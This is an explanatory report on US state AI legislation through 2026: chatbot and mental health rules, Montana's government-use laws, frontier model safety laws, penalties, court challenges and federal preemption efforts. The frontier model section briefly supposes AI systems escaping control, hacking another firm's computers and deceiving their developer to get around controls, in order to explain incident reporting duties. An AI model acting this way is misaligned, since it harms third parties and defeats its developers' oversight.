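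Of the 143 bills, 28 explicitly mentioned a mental health use, 79 would foreseeably affect mental health care, and 36 might do so incidentally. Only six required oversight by a licensed mental health professional. Shumate and colleagues conclude that most of the laws treat mental health as incidental to a broader subject, and they worry that clinicians have had little say in them.

The search was done before California, Illinois and Nevada enacted the laws described above, so the 20 do not include them. It would also have missed any general AI law that never mentions health, even one that applied to a therapy chatbot. The number of relevant laws was therefore probably somewhat higher than 20 at the time of the search, and it is higher now.

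The review also cites a survey that gives a reason for caution about restricting clinicians. Of the 138 psychiatrists surveyed, 45 had used ChatGPT to assist with clinical care. Some of those uses could now be illegal in Illinois or Nevada.

The Yomiuri's ten states are hard to match to either source. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart shows only California and Nevada with a clear rule against AI claiming to be a professional, and Illinois with a related rule on advertising. The review's 11 states had laws on many other subjects. The newspaper probably included narrower statutes that the Forum left out, such as laws reserving the title of nurse for humans.

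### What public bodies must do

Montana passed two laws in 2025 that are easy to confuse. One of them, SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, mainly limits how the government can regulate computing. Kiowa County Press' *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* quotes the bill as requiring any restriction on the lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) defines a compelling government interest as one "of the highest order". A future Montana law restricting AI would need a very strong justification to meet this test, although a later legislature could repeal SB 212.

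Under the same act, those who use AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy. This requirement could apply to a publicly owned water system, but the act has little to do with how a welfare office or police department uses AI.

Montana's *HB 178* (2025) forbids state and local government from using AI in certain ways. One is the surveillance of public spaces, according to the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *AI Legislative Update*. The law makes exceptions for finding a missing, endangered or wanted person, and for facial surveillance that follows the state's separate rules on it.

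HB 178 also requires a Montana agency that publishes AI-made material without review by a responsible person to disclose that AI produced it (Montana Code Annotated, *Required disclosures by government entities*, 2025). A press officer who checks an AI draft before publishing it does not need to label it. The Flathead Beacon reported that police are exempt where disclosure would hinder an investigation or endanger someone.

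The most important rule, set out in Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025), requires a human in a responsible position to review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. The reviewer can reject or change it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mitchell, gave the Flathead Beacon the example of an AI system that finds someone ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state worker would have to review the rejection. For Medicaid applicants, this resembles the rule for private insurers, except that the reviewer need not be a doctor.

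HB 178 does not appear to set a penalty. Its official title lists limits, banned uses, disclosures, human review and definitions, but does not mention penalties. An applicant rejected without human review would probably have to challenge the decision itself.

Texas's HB 149 sets rules for companies and also regulates agencies' use of AI. Kansas and Oregon have banned certain foreign AI systems from state computers. Montana's rules instead depend on what an agency does with a system. The Kansas and Oregon bans would not stop an agency from letting an American system reject benefit claims without human review.

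### The most capable models

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier models, and much of the wording is the same. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

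The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart wrongly gives the threshold for deaths and injuries as 100 people.

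AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the first of the three laws. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months by default.

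SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable rather than setting a level of safety that a model has to reach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends this approach, arguing that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring companies to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification, so the public can at least see when a company weakens its promises.

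Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and caused $10 million in damage, its developer would probably not have to report the break-in unless the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

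The computing threshold is another weakness, because a company that trains an equally dangerous model with less computing than the threshold falls outside the law. The legislature seems to have expected this, since it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The changes brought the act close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE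 Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still tougher than California's SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can write further rules, so the requirements may become stricter without another vote in the legislature. But New York has no equivalent of California's protection for employees who report dangers.

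Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Under the engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, yearly audits start in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

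An auditor would find out whether a company keeps its promises, which is hard for an outsider to judge from published documents. But the audit tests compliance with the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding one could pass every year.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes Illinois's whistleblower protection as better than California's, because large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporting employee monthly and inform directors every quarter. California's SB 53 already contains all of these requirements, and the main thing Illinois added is the audit.

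### What a violation can cost

The table compares these three laws with the two chatbot laws from the previous section and Texas's HB 149 on harmful uses of AI.

| Law | Who is liable | Who enforces it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | The injured person | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
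| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers | The state | Civil penalties |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

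New York and Illinois can also charge a large frontier developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement. A full year would total $365,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

A large frontier developer that fails to report five critical safety incidents could owe at most $5 million under SB 53, or $1 million for each failure. Under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the first failure could cost $1 million and the other four $3 million each, for a total of $13 million. That is 2.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

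Differences in reporting deadlines can matter more than differences in penalty amounts. A developer that reported each of the five incidents ten days after discovering it would owe nothing in California but up to $13 million in New York.

A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents and publish basic information about the model. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would not owe a fine under those laws.

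Under New York's chatbot law, an operator that ran an AI companion for 30 days without a crisis protocol would risk $450,000 in penalties, at $15,000 a day. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), "operator" can include a firm's affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, so the attorney general may be able to pursue the parent company of a start-up that has no money. The attorney general can also sue an operator that is about to break the law.

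Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator would owe the same $450,000 after 450 violations at the minimum of $1,000 each, but only if the people injured sued. A single death could cost the operator far more, because the law does not limit actual damages.

Whether Texas enforces its penalties may depend on Congress. In a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *House Bill No. 149* (2025), the governor said he was signing the bill while Congress was still considering a ban on enforcing state AI laws. If such a ban passed, he would tell state agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funding.

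### Which 13 states set penalties

The Yomiuri counted at least 13 states with penalties, but that figure cannot include every state that punishes an act involving AI. Nearly every state had a law on sexual deepfakes by mid-2025, according to Ballotpedia, and most of those laws carry criminal penalties.

The Korean summary's wording, "criminal penalties for developers", fits far too few states. The penalties in the table are civil, except that New Hampshire's unusual child endangerment law can make a chatbot provider guilty of an offence. Shumate and colleagues reviewed 143 bills and found civil penalties in 100 but criminal penalties in only 11. They defined civil penalties broadly enough to include private lawsuits and orders to suspend a system.

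A third reading, that the figure counts states that impose civil penalties on companies under laws about AI, fits better. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart allows a rough test. It covers 14 states, excluding Delaware, whose resolution only tells a commission to set up a testing programme. Removing Arkansas, whose law on the ownership of AI output gives companies nothing to violate, leaves exactly 13: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, New York, Tennessee, Texas and Utah.

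The match could be a coincidence. The chart describes a penalty or a right to sue for only a few of these states, and the Connecticut and Minnesota laws are general privacy acts with sections on automated decisions. Without those two, the total would be 11. This reading also leaves out Arkansas, although the only criminal law mentioned in the summary of the Yomiuri's article was from Arkansas.

Alternatively, the newspaper may have counted only new penalties and ignored laws that extend old ones, such as the Arkansas amendment on AI-generated images of children that Orrick lists. But that would probably still leave more than 13 states, because many states have created new deepfake offences.

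Texas would be among the 13 states whichever kind of penalty the Yomiuri counted. According to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker*, in June 2025 Texas enacted HB 149, which carries civil penalties; SB 20, which creates a criminal offence for obscene images that appear to show a child; and SB 2373, on AI-assisted financial fraud, which carries both civil and criminal penalties.

Civil penalties for companies are therefore the most likely meaning, though the evidence is thin. If that meaning is right, "at least 13" is far below the number of states where a person can go to prison for what they do with AI.

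## Court rulings and federal efforts to override the laws

The Yomiuri counted enacted laws, which remain in the state code even when a court stops the state from enforcing them. Such an order sometimes restricts officials only in their dealings with the people who sued. The September 2026 order against Montana's election deepfake law, for example, protects one political committee and its founder, and everyone else still has to obey the law.

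A state can also repeal a law before anyone has had to obey it, as Colorado did in May 2026. None of this would have removed a state from the Yomiuri's list, because California, Minnesota, Montana and Colorado all have other AI laws, but it does affect how much regulation the count of 48 states represents.

### California's election deepfake laws

On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted what people could post, and AB 2655 required large platforms to take down deceptive posts that users reported.

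Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", sued within minutes of Newsom signing AB 2839. In July he had posted a video, labelled as a parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Newsom cited the video when he signed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) points out that legislators had introduced the bill in February, before Kohls posted the video.

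Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held on 2 October 2024 that AB 2839 failed this test because California had less restrictive ways to protect its elections. He blocked enforcement of much of the law with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a lawsuit.

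Mendez's final ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), came on 29 August 2025 and went further. Kohls's lawyers summarise it in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running history of the case. Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, and that California had gone straight to "complete censorship" when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers. He also found the law too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

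The judge's reasoning on labels could affect other states, though the vague wording is specific to California's law. California argued that AB 2839 only required a disclaimer. Mendez answered that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and unduly burden speech. Alabama and Montana, like most states with such laws, allow election deepfakes that carry a label, so their laws rely on the kind of requirement he rejected. Still, Kohls's lawyers say California's label would have been too big to fit on his videos, and another judge might accept a smaller one. A ruling by one federal trial judge also does not bind courts in other states.

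Mendez had already struck down AB 2655 on 5 August, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides had filed their main briefs by mid-March 2026. Two free-speech groups backed the challengers in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes only arguments about AB 2655. If the appeal covers only that law, a win for California would restore the duty on platforms but not the restrictions on what people post.

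### Minnesota's two deepfake laws

Minnesota's election deepfake law looks harder to defend than California's. It carries jail terms and has no exception for satire or labelled videos. It has still survived so far, partly because its opponents sued late.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, filed their suit in September 2024, 16 months after the law passed. On 9 February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law during the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the court said Franson's delay undercut the urgency that such a request normally requires. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reported that the appeals judges considered only whether the lower court had abused its discretion.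 That test is lenient, and upholding the refusal under it does not mean the law is constitutional.

The social media company X brought a separate challenge. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported that the court put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended, but let X argue that Section 230, the federal shield for platforms, overrode the law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's request for an early ruling in its favour. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) attributes this to a lack of standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. FindLaw explains that the people who might face charges were X's users, and X had not shown that it was likely to break the law itself. The company did not have this problem in California, where AB 2655 directly imposed a duty on platforms.

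Minnesota's newer law does apply to technology companies. It bans "nudification", the use of AI to turn pictures of real people into nude images, and lets the state fine companies that make this possible, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Legislators approved the ban 197 to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction in early September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes his reasoning that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. xAI had waited 81 days. In both Minnesota cases, then,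 delay counted against the challengers, whereas Kohls had sued California on the day the governor signed its laws.

The lawsuit over the nudification ban continues. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California, because California was restricting political speech and intimate images are easier to regulate. Intimate images probably are easier to regulate, but older laws punish people who publish them, and Minnesota will have to defend fining a company for what its software lets a user create.

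### The moratorium and the executive order

Federal opposition to the state laws began in Congress. In 2025 Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of the budget bill, and that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Forty attorneys general from both parties had opposed a ten-year moratorium, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws. They included Colorado's Phil Weiser, although the state's governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium.

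Trump then acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. The order gives federal officials tasks with deadlines.

| Official | Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | First court action in April |
| Commerce secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not out by May |
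| Commerce secretary | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Depends on the list |
| Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on AI output | 11 March 2026 | Proposal on 1 July |
| Chair of the Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |

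The missing list was therefore a serious obstacle. Cooper and Weaver (2026) noted in a May newsletter, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, that without it nobody could tell which other laws the government might challenge. The broadband penalty applies only to "non-deployment" funds, the part of a state's grant that does not pay for building networks.

The order's exemption for child safety applies only to the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. That bill was not to override lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. The order does not exempt such rules from the task force's work or the Commerce Department's review. In February 2026 the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill on AI transparency, although a Republican had sponsored it and supporters had presented it as a child safety measure.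 *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described this as the first intervention of its kind since the order.

An executive order cannot void a state law because the order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and agency rules authorized by Congress take priority over state law. The president can tell the attorney general to sue Colorado, but a judge decides whether Colorado's law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. If the judge finds no conflict, the state law stands despite the order.

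The order's wording is consistent with the view that it does not itself preempt state laws. It calls for a bill that would preempt them, which would be unnecessary if the order had already done so, and it limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows. Congress sets the conditions on the money it grants to states, so a state that lost funds over an AI law could argue in court that Congress had never attached such a condition. A company that broke a state AI law in January 2026 could not have used the order as a defence.

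On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that called on Congress to stop states from enforcing AI safety and discrimination rules. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while lawmakers in states with such rules objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Some Republicans also resisted. Thad Claggett, who had signed a letter with other Republican state lawmakers and was preparing an AI bill in Ohio, told Axios that he would ask for the White House's views once the bill was ready, but that the states would keep working (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

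### Colorado's AI Act

Axios expected the government to target California's and New York's frontier model laws first, though it noted that Colorado's AI Act was the only law the executive order singled out. The first federal court action came in Colorado.

Colorado legislators passed the act, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It required developers and deployers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". The state first set the law to take effect on 1 February 2026, then delayed it to 30 June.

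xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on the company's side. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. First, it required companies to prevent "disparate impact", where a system with no discriminatory purpose still produces worse results for one race or sex, and the department said this would push companies to treat people differently by race or sex. Second, the act exempted discrimination that was meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. xAI also argued that the act violated its freedom of speech.

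No court ruled on these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because the legislature was about to change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines until it could rule on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed.

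Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that the 2024 act "will not take effect". At the time of the Yomiuri's January count, the 2024 act, Colorado's best-known AI law, had been enacted but was not yet in force.

The Colorado General Assembly's new text, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, drops the term "artificial intelligence" from its title. The table follows the comparison in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

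| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that are a substantial factor in a decision | Any technology that computes results from personal data and materially influences a decision |
| Discrimination | Duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Existing discrimination laws apply |
| Before using the system | Risk policy, impact assessment and notice to the consumer | Notice to the consumer |
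| What developers tell deployers | Includes known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | Intended uses, limitations and categories of training data |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Under SB 26-189, a Denver employer whose software rejects a job applicant in March 2027 must have told the applicant beforehand that it was using the software. The employer must then explain how the applicant can see and correct the data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Even if the employer does neither, the applicant cannot sue under the act. The attorney general can, but must normally give the employer 60 days to fix the problem first. The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation. The 2024 act would also have required the employer to assess the software for discrimination before using it.

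The legislature had begun to back away from the act before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have hurried it. Industry had criticised the act for two years, an attempt to amend it had stalled in early 2025, and legislators had only agreed to delay it in a special session that August. Other states had also backed away from similar rules before Trump signed his order. Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill in March 2025, and Texas narrowed its law the same year so that a discrimination claim requires proof of intent. Connecticut, by contrast, enacted a law on AI in employment decisions in 2026.

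SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit could delay it. EPIC thinks the new law may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removed many of the provisions the company had challenged.

### The Federal Trade Commission's argument

The federal government also objected to Colorado's new law. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed the policy statement that the executive order had called for. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission argues that a state law that makes a company alter an AI model's truthful output makes the company deceive its customers, so the federal ban overrides that law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the target is output that companies steer towards undisclosed aims, including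 ideological ones. The FTC says the new Colorado law raises many of the same concerns as the old one, because the risk of liability pressures developers to change their models' output.

Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* replies that Colorado's original act required companies to guard against discrimination and never expressly required them to build ideological bias into their models. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even people who want federal preemption have doubts about the proposal. Some think it threatens free speech, and others think it may not work in practice.

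A bigger difficulty for the FTC's theory is that SB 26-189 mostly applies Colorado's ordinary discrimination law to automated decisions. If the theory prevailed, a bank could escape state discrimination law by letting software make its lending decisions. A bank also does not seem to deceive anyone when it stops using a scoring model that wrongly marks down one group of applicants. The commission took public comments until 31 July. It can decide which companies to pursue, but the courts would decide whether a state law had been overridden.

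### Congress in December 2026

Only Congress could settle the question nationwide, and its bills have moved away from preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its central compromise is federal rules in exchange for a three-year limit on state ones, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

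The draft would have affected few of the laws in the Yomiuri's count. Its preemption clause covered state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that laws on companion chatbots would survive, but that the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois might not. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall as written because it would displace so much state law.

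Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. A week later, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). State officials can want federal rules and still oppose preemption, since Congress could set a minimum and let states go further.

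Trahan released her revised FRONTIER Act in November. It sets a federal floor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

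The three bills differ in their other requirements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so state laws would matter most under that bill.

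None of them is law, and preemption could return. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, October 2026) described a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and January, when the new Congress meets. Democrats will control that Congress, which makes a broad moratorium less likely, though Trump could veto a bill that he thought gave the states too much freedom.

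The administration's position has also changed. It called state rules cumbersome in December 2025, but Bullock dates a marked shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Illinois's law, which the June draft might have overridden, does not require outside audits until 2028.

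### A patchwork or a consensus

The executive order says that fifty sets of state AI rules are harder to follow than one, especially for start-ups that cannot afford a team of lawyers. It also says that some states make companies build ideology into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders, so that a California rule governs a product sold in Ohio. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, would keep protections such as child safety and transparency in a national framework and exclude what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

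The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, disagrees with the first complaint. It interprets 276 enacted state AI bills as a consensus among the states. The total alone is not enough to establish a consensus, because the laws could conflict with one another. What the laws cover and who passed them are better evidence.

Brennen found that the parties agreed more on which subjects to regulate in 2026 than in 2025. Republican and Democratic states both passed laws on chatbots and on AI in mental health care, and at least six new laws restrict how health insurers use AI, including one in Republican Iowa and one in Democratic Washington. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties was 31%, compared with 32% in 2025. Legislators from the two parties were mostly reaching similar conclusions in separate states rather than sponsoring bills together.

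The Institute's own polling supports it on one subject, child safety. Transformer cites the Institute's finding that 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters want Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth. But the question was about Congress, so someone who wanted a single national rule could easily have agreed.

States that agree on what to regulate can still write different rules. For example, they set different intervals for chatbot reminders and different deadlines for reporting incidents with frontier models. These differences cost companies money, but a company can usually comply by following the strictest version everywhere, as when hourly reminders satisfy a three-hour rule. The administration's case would be much stronger if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's, but the rules on reminders and incident reports don't conflict in that way.

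Counting laws also overstates the burden, since only 28 of the 144 AI laws in MultiState's 2025 breakdown put duties on private developers or deployers. The complaint about a patchwork is strongest for rules on chatbots, hiring and frontier models, where the same company has to comply in many states and the definitions vary. A national rule would save companies work in those areas. How well it protected people would depend on how strict Congress made it, and a three-year preemption with weak federal standards could leave them with less protection than they have now.

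### Whether federal pressure slowed the states

The best available test of the executive order's effect compares the first half of 2025, before the order, with the first half of 2026, after it. Brennen counted 121 AI laws in 39 states in the first period and 109 laws in 29 states in the second. The number of laws fell by about a tenth and the number of states by about a quarter, while the average number of laws per legislating state rose from 3.1 to 3.8. That pattern would fit the explanation that the threat deterred hesitant states but not determined ones.

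The legislative calendar could also explain four of the ten missing states. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota all passed AI laws in 2025, most or all of them before July, but they have no regular sessions in even-numbered years. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session on 1 July 2026. If the four that did not meet are among the other 11, only about seven states finished a session without passing an AI law.

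Some legislatures had also already passed the laws they wanted. By the end of 2025, for example, nearly every state had a deepfake law. A state that made sexual deepfakes a crime in 2025 had little reason to pass another such law in 2026.

States under full Republican control were slightly less likely to have passed AI laws than those under full Democratic control, at about 61% compared with 69%. If the administration's threats had worked, one might expect a larger gap between the parties, or states with more broadband money at stake to have held back more than others.

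The broadband figures weakly support the same conclusion. States with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in federal broadband funds, and states without them had $921 million. California has one of the largest grants and was in the second group only because its session had not finished. Moving it to the first group changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. Brennen reverses these two figures, but only this order is arithmetically consistent with the first pair. The gap shrinks from $179 million to $94 million, which is too small to show much across 50 states of very different sizes.

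Federal pressure may have affected the content of state laws more than their number. Chatbot laws spread quickly in 2026, and child safety was one of the subjects that the order had told White House advisers to leave to the states. But parents were suing Character.AI and OpenAI before the order existed, and legislators would probably have acted anyway. States passed 28 laws on data centres, another exempt subject, by July 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. The content of these laws did change, as states that had mostly offered data centres tax breaks began to impose conditions on them.

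Individual bills provide more direct evidence. Ungovr blamed the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills partly on pressure from the administration and fear that the state would lose broadband money. The Utah bill that the White House opposed probably also failed, because Brennen found only Illinois close to passing a new law on frontier models. But California's leaders were not deterred. In November, they proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to Hashim and colleagues.

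The totals cannot be used to separate the executive order's effect from the effects of the legislative calendar and existing state laws, because nobody can observe the 2026 sessions without the order. Comparing 2027 with 2025 would at least remove the calendar problem. To learn what the federal pressure did, a researcher would also have to ask legislators why particular bills failed.

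## How the laws are enforced and obeyed

Official records, such as criminal charges, complaints and letters from attorneys general, show how often anyone uses a law. They are weak evidence of how many people obey it, since a law with no prosecutions could be widely obeyed or widely ignored. Compliance has to be measured directly, for example by counting how many AI-made campaign ads carry a label.

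### Complaints about election deepfakes

Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, compared the election deepfake laws of 18 states for Tech Policy Press. Larkin found "no apparent prosecutions" from the 2024 elections and called the laws largely symbolic. But the comparison relies mainly on the text of the statutes and doesn't describe a search of court files. It also appeared only two months after the vote, so it could have missed cases that took longer to bring. Prosecutions are also the wrong measure for some states, since Colorado, Oregon and Utah set civil penalties instead of criminal ones. In 14 of the 18 states, a court can order an offender to stop using the material.

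The best-known deepfake of that election year did lead to charges, but under older laws. In January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Prosecutors charged the man responsible with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and federal regulators fined him $6 million for breaking caller ID rules. New York prosecutors also used an older offence in 2026. ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026) reported that a former candidate faced a forgery charge for allegedly using AI to post fake endorsements and news articles.

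The election laws were used more in 2026. In July 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) described the first two investigations under Oregon's 2024 disclosure law. One concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who posted a series of unlabelled videos before losing a Republican congressional primary in May. The most lurid, which had more than 300,000 views on Facebook, shows the governor and a congresswoman menacing children in what looks like a Satanic ritual.

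Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000, but he has a good defence, because the law covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe and exempts satire. The other investigation concerns a candidate for county commissioner who may have used AI-generated images of herself. Such images are much easier to believe, so her case could be the better test of the law.

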